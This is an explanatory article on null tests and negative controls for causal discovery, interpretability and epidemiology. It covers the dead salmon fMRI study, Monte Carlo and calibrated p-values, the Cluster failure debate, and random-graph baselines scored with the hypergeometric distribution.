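# Negative controls and null datasets for testing causal discovery and interpretability methods

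## What a null test is and how its result is computed

A null test runs an analysis method on material that lacks whatever the method looks for, and records how often the method reports it anyway. Such tests matter most where researchers cannot check an answer directly. This is usually true of real cases in causal discovery, which infers cause-and-effect relations from data, and in interpretability, which seeks to explain how a trained neural network produces its output. In both fields, however, researchers can often build or find a case where they know there is nothing to detect.

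*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is a well-known example from brain imaging. The team put a dead salmon into a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations, each for ten seconds followed by twelve seconds of rest, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Software then divided the scan into small cubes, called voxels, and tested whether the signal in each one differed between photograph and rest. The threshold was p < 0.001, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the photographs had no effect. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. After the team corrected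 for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

The uncorrected result is close to what chance predicts. At a threshold of 0.001, about eight of 8,064 voxels pass by chance on average. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives (reported relations, features or mechanisms that are not there) tend to form clusters that look like active regions on a brain image.

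Uncorrected analyses were not unusual at the time. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests, as had only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that the share had risen to 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017, though it is hard to tell how much of that change the salmon study caused.

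A negative control is a condition in which a sound method should find nothing, run alongside the real analysis. The salmon scan was one, and the team later gave the same task to people. The recording is a null dataset, meaning data built or chosen so that the relation of interest is absent. Researchers also need a positive control, a condition in which the structure is present, because a method that never reports anything would pass every negative control.

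### The methods under test

A causal discovery method takes a table of data, whose rows are cases and whose columns are variables, and outputs a causal graph. This is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard example. It starts by linking every pair of variables. It then tests each linked pair for dependence, first directly and then while holding sets of other variables fixed, and deletes the link as soon as a test finds no dependence. The remaining links form the skeleton, a causal graph without its arrowheads.

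The method adds arrowheads last, and only where the pattern of independences forces a direction. If X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other, and the test that found X and Y independent did not hold Z fixed, both arrows must point into Z. Other links stay undirected because several graphs imply the same independences. The direction of these links is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence singles out one answer, up to stated symmetries.

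An interpretability method takes a network as input and outputs an explanation. An attribution method scores how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to the network's output. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from the network's internal activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites those activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour, and its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of all of these giving plausible results on networks with random weights.

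### Nulls in the data, the labels, the answer and the network

Every null removes one connection between the material and the finding and preserves the rest. The choice of what to remove and what to preserve determines what the comparison can test.

To make the data null, a researcher can shuffle each column of a table separately, which preserves each variable's distribution but removes any relation between the variables. The researcher then measures how often the method still reports links. This estimates its type I error rate, the probability that a test reports a finding when the null hypothesis (here, that the variables are unrelated) is true. Shuffling a time series also removes its dependence on its own past, so a method may report few false links in shuffled series but many in real series that drift independently of each other. Recordings such as the fMRI scan of a dead salmon avoid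 this problem because they keep the noise of the real instrument.

Shuffling only the labels is a milder intervention. It preserves the structure of the inputs and the frequencies of the labels but breaks the pairing between them. The score of a probe trained on shuffled labels measures what the probe can achieve through flexibility alone, because there is no relation to learn.

A null answer replaces the method's output with a random one and leaves the data and the true solution unchanged. The random output's score is the random-answer baseline. For causal graphs, the score might be the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which is the number of edge additions, removals and reversals that separate an estimated graph from the true one, or the share of links that are correct. Suppose there are 10 variables, and so 45 possible links, and the true graph contains 30 of them. A random graph with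 30 links will have 20 correct links on average, or two thirds, without using the data. Comparing the method's score with this baseline shows whether its use of the data added anything to that score.

Interpretability methods can also be tested on a randomised network, a null with no direct equivalent in causal discovery. This network has the same architecture as the one being studied, but some or all of its weights are drawn at random. Because the inputs and the interpretability method also stay the same, comparing the two networks' results shows whether an explanation depends on anything learned in the weights that were randomised. A randomised network still transforms its inputs and carries information about them forward, so something found in it may well be real, but it cannot be a product of training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists narrower variants, such as resetting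 a single block of the network or using a partially trained copy, which help locate the source of a finding.

The choice among these nulls can reverse a conclusion. For example, a probe may perform far better than it does on shuffled labels but no better than it does on a randomised network. The property can then be read from the activations, but training may not have put it there.

### From null scores to a p-value

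Suppose that a researcher has one observed score and B null scores, each from a fresh shuffle or a fresh random network. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

For a score where lower is better, such as the SHD, the count is of null scores at least as low.

The formula ranks the observed score among the B null scores. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed score is one more draw of the same kind, so it is equally likely to land at any of the B + 1 places. The chance that it comes out on top is 1/(B + 1), the chance that it is among the top two is 2/(B + 1), and so on. The added 1 in the numerator counts the observed score itself. Leaving it out raises the error rate substantially when B is small. With B = 20 and the naive formula (count divided by B), a p-value of 0.05 or less requires at most one null score as high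 as the observed one. Under the null hypothesis, that happens in 2 cases out of 21, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 9.5%. The naive formula can also return a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

In an invented example, a probe reads a property off a network with an accuracy of 0.68. The researcher shuffles the labels 20 times, retrains and rescores the probe each time, and obtains 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56, 0.57, 0.59, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.72. One null score is at least as high as 0.68, so p = (1 + 1)/21 = 0.095, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 although the average null score is only 0.54. An accuracy of 0.75 would have given p = 1/21 = 0.048, and so would an accuracy of 0.99, because 20 null scores cannot produce a lower p-value. A p-value of 0.001 requires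 at least 999 null scores. The null scores are therefore worth reporting alongside the p-value, which does not show how far the observed score exceeded them.

The ranking argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that under the null hypothesis, the joint distribution of the observed and null scores is the same whichever of them is the observed one. Shuffled labels meet this condition if the cases are independent draws from one population. But if, for example, a dataset has forty sentences from each of ten documents and all sentences in a document share a label, shuffling sentence by sentence violates the condition because it gives different labels to sentences from the same document. Shuffling the labels between whole documents avoids this problem.

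When a null test compares a trained network with randomised networks, they are exchangeable only under the hypothesis that training did nothing relevant to the score. A low p-value is grounds for rejecting that hypothesis, but it does not confirm the researcher's particular explanation.

### Many tests at once

The p-value above applies to a single test. A researcher who tests 1,000 true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level should expect 50 false positives. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a typical brain imaging experiment involves more than 100,000 tests, which would produce up to about 100 false-positive voxels at p < 0.001. The same problem is less visible in causal discovery. Fifty unrelated variables form 1,225 pairs, and the first round of the PC algorithm at the 0.05 level would leave about 61 of those pairs linked, although later rounds may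 remove some of the links.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, each p-value must fall below 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of one or more false positives across all the tests, to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the correction reduces sensitivity. Bennett and colleagues consider it too strict for most brain scans, because the signals of neighbouring voxels are correlated and there are fewer separate questions than voxels. It also increases the computation needed for Monte Carlo p-values, since a p-value of 0.00005 requires at least 19,999 null scores.

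Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less severe procedure in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among all reported findings. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the p-value at rank k with k × q/m, where q is the tolerated rate, and finds the largest k at which the p-value does not exceed this limit. Everything up to that rank counts as a finding. Here is an invented list with m = 10 and q = 0.05:

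| Rank k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Limit (k × 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

The largest rank that meets its limit is 5, so the procedure reports five findings. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.017 exceeds its limit of 0.015. Without correction, there would be six findings, and with Bonferroni only one. The limit is based on the expected number of false positives. A cut-off at 0.024 would produce at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives on average, which is just under 5% of five findings. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.

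On a null dataset, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Every finding is false, so the share of false findings is 1 whenever there is any finding.

### Using null data to test the test itself

Corrections rest on assumptions of their own, and null data can check those too. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common software packages for functional MRI. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, using invented task timings. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), which reports an earlier round of the same work, describes four of these timings, including one that alternates ten seconds of pretended activity with ten seconds of rest. For each combination of settings, the researchers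 drew random groups 1,000 times and counted the analyses with at least one significant result. Because nobody had performed the task, the proportion of such analyses gives the family-wise error rate, which the software was supposed to hold at 5%. The 2016 study consisted of about three million group analyses.

When the software tested each voxel separately, the error rate was at most 5% and often lower. For cluster inference, the measured rate reached 70%. This method first keeps all voxels that pass a preliminary threshold, then tests whether any connected clump of them is larger than chance would produce. To calculate how large a clump chance can produce, the packages need a model of how the similarity of noise between voxels decreases with distance. They assumed that it follows a Gaussian curve, but in real scans it decreases much more slowly, so large clumps arise by chance more often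 than the model predicts. *Cluster failure* identifies this as the principal cause of the high error rates. A permutation test, which builds its null distribution by rearranging the scans and needs no such model, had an error rate close to 5% in most settings.

The 2015 study also tested a popular rule of thumb that reports a cluster if it has at least ten adjacent voxels, each with an uncorrected p < 0.001. The rule produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of the null analyses for all but one of the software functions. The salmon study used nearly the same rule, with a minimum of three voxels, to detect the fish's apparent brain activity.

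The original article claimed that these results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the whole literature, and the press repeated the claim. The *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016) withdrew the number. The NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) reports that the new wording refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results, and that the journal at first declined to print the correction because it changed an interpretation rather than a fact. Nichols told Scientific American, in *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*, that his new estimate was roughly 3,500. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the most problematic setting, a preliminary threshold of 0.01. Those studies are not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would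 survive a better test.

Other researchers objected to the 70% figure. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), who maintain AFNI, called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" in *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates*. They noted that most of the measured rates lay between 20% and 40% at a preliminary threshold of 0.01, and between 5% and 15% at 0.001. Eklund and colleagues replied that the 70% came from a single combination of data and settings and conceded that it had given too pessimistic a view. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that cluster inference fails only at low preliminary thresholds, as its underlying theory predicts. They are right about where the failure is severe, but rates of up to 15% at the stricter threshold are still three times the nominal value. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary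 on *Cluster failure*, added that the results also depend heavily on the spatial resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which the study had not varied.

The neuroscientist Scott Slotnick raised a more basic objection, arguing that resting brains are active and so their scans are not null data. How much this matters depends on the comparison. When researchers randomly split a pool of similar people and test for a difference between the halves, the null hypothesis is true by construction, whatever the brains are doing. When they test whether a single group responds to the invented task, it is true only if no signal in the scans consistently follows the task's timing across people. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that four different task timings had given similar error rates, which would be unlikely if synchronised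 brain activity were the cause. They had also found the same slowly fading similarity in the noise of real task scans, and the same error rates when they randomly split people who had performed a real task.

This defence holds for the comparison of two groups, but Slotnick's doubt was partly justified for the single group, though for a different reason than he gave. With a single group, even the permutation test had produced too many false positives, up to 40% by the count of Cox and colleagues. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues reanalysed the scans. They first gave every person a different random timing, which did not lower the error rates. They then mapped the false clusters and found many near a large vein at the top of the head, especially in the scans from the Finnish city of Oulu. The signal near the vein happened to correlate with the invented tasks in many people at once. After they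 removed such artefacts from the scans and tested for changes in both directions, the permutation test's false positive rate fell to its nominal 5% at all three sites. The rate for the standard cluster test in FSL was still above 5% on the same cleaned scans.

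## Known-null pairs in observational studies

Shuffling removes misleading relations along with causal ones, so shuffled data cannot show how often an observational study mistakes one for the other. Such mistakes usually come from confounding, in which a common cause of the exposure, such as a drug or vaccine, and the outcome, such as a disease, creates an association between them even if neither affects the other. To detect confounding, epidemiologists repeat their analysis on a known-null pair, two real variables that cannot be causally related but may still be associated because the same confounders affect both.

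Influenza vaccination in older people is a well-known example. Vaccinated people had lower rates of death and hospital admission during the influenza season, but they also did better before the season, when the virus was not yet circulating and the vaccine could not have prevented influenza deaths. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) describes the apparent protection as strongest before the season, while *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes the association with hospital admission as virtually the same before and during it. The likely explanation is that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. The vaccine may still work, but the comparison during the season probably overstates its benefit.

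### Sharing the confounders

Lipsitch and colleagues distinguish two types of negative control. A negative control outcome is a variable that the exposure cannot affect, such as death before the influenza season in a study of influenza vaccination. A negative control exposure is a variable that cannot affect the outcome. For example, researchers studying air pollution have used pollution levels on the day after the outcome.

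Both types of negative control must also meet a condition that Lipsitch and colleagues call U-comparability, where U stands for the unmeasured confounders. A negative control outcome must share the same common causes with the exposure as the real outcome does. Frailty, for instance, can affect both whether people get vaccinated and how likely they are to die in any month. A negative control exposure must share the same common causes with the outcome as the real exposure does. The match is usually only approximate, and researchers cannot check it directly because they have not measured U.

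This condition rules out many variables that have no causal effect on the outcome. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, give the last digit of a person's zip code as an example of a poor control. It is effectively random, so an analysis would find no association with disease even if the real comparison were badly confounded. Other foods would be better controls in a study of diet. Some causal discovery researchers also use the term "negative controls" for random graphs that serve only as a baseline for scores, and these do not meet the condition.

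Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that an association with the control may come from measurement error or from how people entered the study, and that two opposing biases can cancel out and hide confounding. For this reason, *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to write down the sources and direction of bias they expect before choosing a control.

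### Empirical calibration

A single negative control can indicate bias, but estimating how large the bias tends to be requires many. Schuemie and colleagues used dozens of negative controls to correct the p-values of drug safety studies, a method known as empirical calibration.

The researcher first collects drug–outcome pairs believed to be null and analyses each one exactly as in the main study. Each analysis yields an estimated log relative risk and a standard error (SE), which measures the random error from limited data. If a drug has no effect, the true log relative risk is zero, so any other estimate reflects bias, random error or both.

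To separate bias from random error, Schuemie and colleagues assume that the biases of the controls follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Each control's estimate then follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s² + SE², where SE is the estimate's standard error. The researcher finds the values of m and s that make the observed estimates most probable. Using the standard deviation of the estimates as s would overstate it, because random error also spreads the estimates out.

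The last step compares the drug of interest with this fitted distribution:

z = (estimate − m) / √(s² + SE²)

The two-sided p-value comes from comparing z with a standard normal distribution. The usual test is the special case where m and s are both zero.

Suppose a study finds a log relative risk of 0.5, meaning that the drug appears to raise the risk by 65%, with an SE of 0.15. The usual test gives z = 0.5/0.15 = 3.33 and p of about 0.001. If the controls have m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the calibrated value is z = (0.5 − 0.2)/√(0.04 + 0.0225) = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, and p is about 0.23. Adding patients would reduce SE but not s, so even with an unlimited number of patients and the same estimate, z would rise only to 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.13.

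### What the drug studies found

Schuemie and colleagues first reproduced three published analyses in US medical databases. One, a cohort study, compared people who took isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, with people who did not, to see whether the drug was linked to acute liver injury. The other two examined whether sertraline, an antidepressant, was linked to bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The case–control study compared past sertraline use in people with and without bleeding, and the self-controlled study compared periods on and off the drug within the same person. All three reproductions found a harmful effect with p < 0.001, as the originals had.

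The team then ran each analysis on drugs they believed did not cause the outcome. A drug qualified if its US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label did not list the outcome or anything related, a reference book on drug-induced diseases did not name the drug as a cause, and a manual literature search found no study showing that it caused the outcome. A sound test should find significant effects for about 5% of such drugs.

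| Design | Controls with p < 0.05 | The same after calibration | m | s | Drug of interest | Its calibrated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | −0.05 | 0.54 | Isoniazid, odds ratio 4.0 | 0.01 |
| Case–control | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Sertraline, odds ratio 2.2 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.79 | 0.28 | Sertraline, rate ratio 2.1 | 0.84 |

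The article labels the s values as variances, but they are standard deviations. OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of p-values*, a guide to software for the method, shows this for the self-controlled design.

The case–control value of m corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5, so a typical drug with no effect on bleeding looked slightly more harmful than sertraline. Part of this bias was predictable, because six of the controls were treatments for ulcers or anaemia, and patients with bleeding are more likely to take such drugs anyway. Removing these six lowered m to 0.76 and s to 0.22, so most of the bias remained.

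The cohort design had almost no bias on average, yet half of its controls appeared significantly harmful or protective. The average is a poor guide to any single estimate when s is 0.54. The model implies that 95% of drugs with no effect would have a bias equivalent to an odds ratio between about 0.3 and 2.7. Isoniazid's estimate of 4.0 lies outside this range, which is why it remained significant after calibration.

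The team obtained the counts after calibration by leaving out each control in turn, fitting m and s to the others, and calculating the p-value of the one left out. The five significant controls in the case–control design are more than twice the expected number, but a perfectly calibrated test on 46 independent controls would produce five or more about 8% of the time.

### How much of the literature is affected

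Schuemie and colleagues also applied the method to published research. They text-mined effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies and found that 82% of the estimates were statistically significant. They had no controls for these studies, so they recalculated the p-values under assumed amounts of bias. The share of estimates that were significant fell to 38% with m = 0 and s = 0.25, and to 14% with m and s both at 0.5. They concluded from the milder assumption that at least 54% of the significant findings would not be significant after calibration.

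"At least" is too strong, because the figure assumes that s is 0.25 or more. All three reproduced designs had an s that large, but other studies have had much less bias. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a large cohort study, 95% of estimates for outcomes without a true effect should lie between hazard ratios of 0.88 and 1.18, which implies an s of about 0.07. A finding that loses significance is also not necessarily false, since a real effect can be smaller than the uncertainty about bias.

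However, even a small bias matters in a large dataset. In the skin disease study, 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration, even at a threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the controls were significant, and neither were the associations between stress and the eight diseases.

### Does the bias carry over?

Calibration assumes that the bias of the drug of interest is exchangeable with that of the controls. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, tested calibration when this assumption fails. In their simulations, mild violations of the method's assumptions made it too conservative, while extreme ones produced more false positives than the nominal rate. Nobody knows how severe the violations are in real data, and Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen concluded that routine use was premature.

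In one of their simulations, the controls have an average odds ratio of 3 and the drug of interest has little bias. They chose this scenario because doctors prescribe new drugs differently from the older ones that usually serve as controls. Calibration would then subtract a bias that the new drug's estimate does not have. If the controls' estimates varied little, a new drug that had no effect or even doubled the risk could appear significantly protective.

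In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016) replied that no researcher would continue with an analysis whose controls all showed an odds ratio near 3. They added that real controls vary far more than the simulated ones. Their example compares two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, using control outcomes as different as ingrowing nails and obsessive compulsive disorder. When they left out one control at a time, the p-values were again well calibrated. But they conceded that this shows exchangeability only among the controls and that they had no evidence for pairs outside the set.

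The reply is convincing about that simulation, because such a large and uniform bias would be hard to overlook. It is weaker on the reverse case, in which the controls show little bias but the estimate for the drug of interest is badly biased. Schuemie and colleagues argue that researchers can be confident in the calibrated p-value when the controls show little or no bias. That confidence is justified only if the controls were subject to the confounding that affects the drug of interest. Otherwise m and s will be close to zero, and calibration will barely change the biased result.

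The second objection was that calibration makes real effects harder to detect, and Schuemie and colleagues accept this. In their painkiller comparison without any adjustment for confounding, no relative risk between 0.6 and 2.1 could reach significance after calibration, however many patients the study had. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* measured this loss of sensitivity with positive controls, outcomes into which the researchers had built a known effect. Calibration restored the type I error rate to 5% but typically increased the share of real effects the analysis missed.

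Schuemie and colleagues attribute this loss to the data and the study design. When they matched celecoxib users with similar diclofenac users, most of the bias disappeared, and the calibrated and ordinary p-values were nearly the same. If missing a real harm is the greater concern, they recommend keeping the calibrated p-value and raising the threshold, so that researchers know how many more false positives to expect. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen prefer to describe random and systematic error separately. A study can do both by reporting m and s alongside both p-values.

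### When a known null is wrong

The method also fails if the controls are not null. The 2014 selection criteria mostly required an absence of evidence of an effect, so a drug with a real effect that nobody had studied could pass. Indirect effects are another risk. As OHDSI's *Method Validity* explains, a drug that raises blood pressure can cause heart disease even if it has no direct effect on the heart.

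Schuemie and colleagues expected a few negative controls with real effects to make little difference, but this depends on the number of controls. In a hypothetical set of ten very large control studies, nine have a log relative risk of exactly zero and one has a log relative risk of 1.0. The fitted null distribution has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a harmful drug would need an estimated relative risk of at least 2.0 to be significant, however precise the estimate. If one of 46 controls were invalid in the same way, the minimum would be about 1.4.

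Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes fitting two normal distributions instead of one, so that invalid controls don't distort the null distribution. In simulations, this detected real effects more often than the original method. But identifying which of the two groups is null requires a further assumption, such as that most of the controls are valid.

### Searching for valid controls

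A different approach is to test candidate controls against the data. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi, 2022) presents an algorithm that looks for disconnected negative controls, which are variables that the unmeasured confounder U affects but that have no other causal link to the treatment or the outcome.

The test uses a pattern in the covariances, which measure how strongly variables vary together. Suppose that U has a variance of 1 and affects four variables A, B, C and D with strengths a, b, c and d, and that nothing else connects them. The covariance of A and B is then ab, that of A and C is ac, and so on. It follows that

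cov(A,C) × cov(B,D) − cov(A,D) × cov(B,C) = (ac)(bd) − (ad)(bc) = 0

This is called a vanishing tetrad. If A also affects C directly, cov(A,C) contains an extra term, and the difference is generally not zero. DANCE applies this test to sets of three candidates together with the treatment or the outcome. It then uses pairs of accepted candidates as stand-ins for U to remove the confounding from the estimated treatment effect, and combines the results.

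The proof that this works relies on strong assumptions. A single unmeasured confounder, U, which may be a weighted sum of several factors, must directly affect every measured variable. No measured variable may directly cause the treatment or outcome, or be directly caused by them, except that the treatment may affect the outcome. The assumption that U affects every candidate is essential because a random number would also pass the tetrad test. Its covariances with the other variables are all zero, so both products are zero too. DANCE accepts candidates when the test does not reject the hypothesis that a tetrad vanishes, so with little data it may accept candidates whose tetrads do not vanish.

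Shi, Wyss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate the use of an automated approach to find disconnected negative controls*, plan to test DANCE for Sentinel, the FDA's drug safety monitoring system. They will add simulated treatments, outcomes and candidate controls to real patient records. Some of the controls will be deliberately invalid, including variables unrelated to everything else and variables that affect both treatment and outcome. They will also apply a test designed for normally distributed data to yes-or-no variables, and they acknowledge that this use has no theoretical support. The FDA aims to complete its two projects on negative controls by 30 September 2027.

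### Falsifying predictive algorithms

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) adapts the idea to algorithms that predict outcomes for people. An admissions algorithm should predict who would do well, but developers cannot observe this for every applicant, so they often rely on past admissions decisions instead. St George's Medical School in London withdrew an algorithm that screened out women and racial minorities, as it had learned to do from past decisions. Testing how accurately it predicted those decisions would not have revealed the problem.

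The proposed test checks whether an algorithm predicts the outcomes it should predict better than one it should not, a requirement known as discriminant validity. The researcher chooses one or more permissible outcomes, such as grades or later employment, and an impermissible one, such as race or gender. The researcher then recalibrates the algorithm's scores for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not drive the comparison. The algorithm passes if its expected prediction error is larger for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one.

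The impermissible outcome, race, serves as a negative control, but it is not a known null. Race may be correlated with grades, so even a sound algorithm may predict race to some extent. The test therefore compares the algorithm's errors in predicting race and grades instead of requiring that it cannot predict race. An algorithm can pass while predicting race fairly well if it predicts grades better.

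Coston's test also reverses the usual null hypothesis. In an ordinary negative control analysis, the null hypothesis is that there is no bias, so a study with little data will often pass. Here the null hypothesis is that the algorithm lacks discriminant validity, and the algorithm passes only if the data give strong evidence against this. A failure is inconclusive, since it can result from a small sample as well as from a flawed algorithm. In an admissions example, the test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race.

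## Random graphs as a baseline for causal discovery

Developers of causal discovery algorithms usually test them on simulated data. They draw a causal graph, generate data from it, run the algorithm and compare its output with the graph. Unlike most epidemiologists, they know the true graph, but they still have to decide what counts as a good score. Most studies compare a new algorithm with older ones, but beating an older algorithm does not show that either works.

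Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, proposed that every evaluation also report how well random graphs score. Some benchmarks had already included a random baseline. Petersen cites Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), who reported the score of a single random guess. One guess doesn't show how much random scores vary, so Petersen worked out their full distribution.

### Precision and recall under random guessing

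The simplest scores ignore arrow direction and compare skeletons. Precision is the share of estimated links that are in the true graph. Recall is the share of true links that the algorithm found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Petersen's opening example scores random guesses against a true graph with 5 variables and 8 links. Across 1,000 random graphs with 7 links each, the median number of correct links was 6, which gives a precision of 6/7 = 0.86 and a recall of 6/8 = 0.75. Established algorithms get similar scores on simulated data and usually much lower ones on real benchmark data.

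An urn explains why guessing does so well. Suppose that the urn contains one ball for each possible link, M in total. With d variables, M = d(d − 1)/2. The T links in the true graph are white balls and the rest are blue. To guess G links at random is to draw G balls without putting any back. The number of white balls among them, K, is the number of correct links, and it follows the hypergeometric distribution:

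P(K = k) = C(T, k) × C(M − T, G − k) / C(M, G)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The denominator counts all guesses with G links, and the numerator counts those with exactly k correct links.

Each ball drawn is white with probability T/M, so K is G × T/M on average. Dividing by G gives the expected precision, and dividing by T gives the expected recall:

expected precision = T/M

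expected recall = G/M

The density of a graph is its number of links divided by the number possible. The expected precision of a random guess is therefore the density of the true graph, and its expected recall is the density of the guess. In the five-variable example, M = 10, T = 8 and G = 7, so the expected precision is 0.80 and the expected recall is 0.70. Only three outcomes are possible:

| Correct links | Probability | Precision | Recall |
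|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.467 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.467 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.067 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A random guess has perfect precision about once in 15 attempts. For a fixed density, the expected precision does not depend on the number of variables, so it would be the same for a graph with 100 variables.

The F1 score simplifies to 2K/(G + T), so its expected value is

expected F1 = 2GT / (M(G + T)) = (2T/M) × G/(G + T)

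The first factor does not depend on the guess, and the second rises with every link added, so each extra link raises the expected F1 until the guess links every pair of variables. In the example, the expected F1 is 0.75 with 7 links and 0.89 with all 10. If the true graph had only 5 links, a random guess of 5 links would have an expected F1 of 0.50, and linking every pair would give 0.67. Expected precision stays the same however many links the guess contains.

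Scores that count correct absences have the opposite weakness, because random guesses score close to 1 when the graphs are sparse. Specificity is the share of truly unlinked pairs that the algorithm left unlinked, and its expected value for a random guess is 1 − G/M. Negative predictive value is the share of pairs left unlinked that are truly unlinked, and its expected value for a random guess is 1 − T/M.

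### An exact test for the skeleton

The same distribution can be used to test whether an algorithm's skeleton is better than a guess. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm placed its G links at random, and the p-value is the probability that a random guess would contain at least as many correct links as the algorithm found. This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test and requires no simulation.

Petersen applied the test to an earlier study of 3,145 Danish men, which had looked for causes of depression and heart disease. The study compared two causal graphs of the same 22 variables. Two experts had drawn one from existing research and their knowledge of the subject. The other came from temporal PC, a version of the PC algorithm that uses the order of the variables in time. The researchers had set temporal PC to place as many links as the experts, 30 out of a possible 231. The two graphs shared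 10 links. Nine of these had the same direction in both graphs, and temporal PC left the other undirected.

Two random graphs of this size would share 30 × 30/231 = 3.9 links on average. The probability of sharing 10 or more is 0.002, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Temporal PC's precision and recall were both only 0.33, but random guessing would average 0.13. Its specificity of 0.90 looks much better but is barely above the 0.87 expected from guessing.

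This result depends on treating the experts' graph as the truth, and 20 of the algorithm's 30 links are missing from that graph. The result also doesn't show why the two graphs overlap. For example, if the experts and the algorithm both tended to link variables from the same period of life, their graphs would share more links than expected from uniform random guessing, even if neither was good at choosing among those variables.

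The test is conservative because K can only be a whole number. In the five-variable example, a guess whose 7 links are all correct has a p-value of 0.067, so no guess with 7 links could reach significance at the 0.05 level. Petersen does not consider this a serious problem, because an algorithm should beat random guessing by a wide margin. That is reasonable for larger graphs, but a non-significant result on a very small graph is weak evidence against an algorithm.

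### A baseline for any score

The urn argument does not work for scores that depend on the direction of the arrows. If a graph already contains X → Y → Z, an arrow from Z to X would create a cycle, so the arrows are not independent draws. For such scores, Petersen estimates the baseline by simulation:

1. Run the simulation study as usual, and store each true graph and the number of links in each estimated graph.
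2. Draw a large number of random graphs, such as 1,000, taking their numbers of links from those stored in step 1.
3. Score each random graph against one of the true graphs.
4. Compare the algorithm with the random graphs pair by pair, and count how often the random graph does at least as well.

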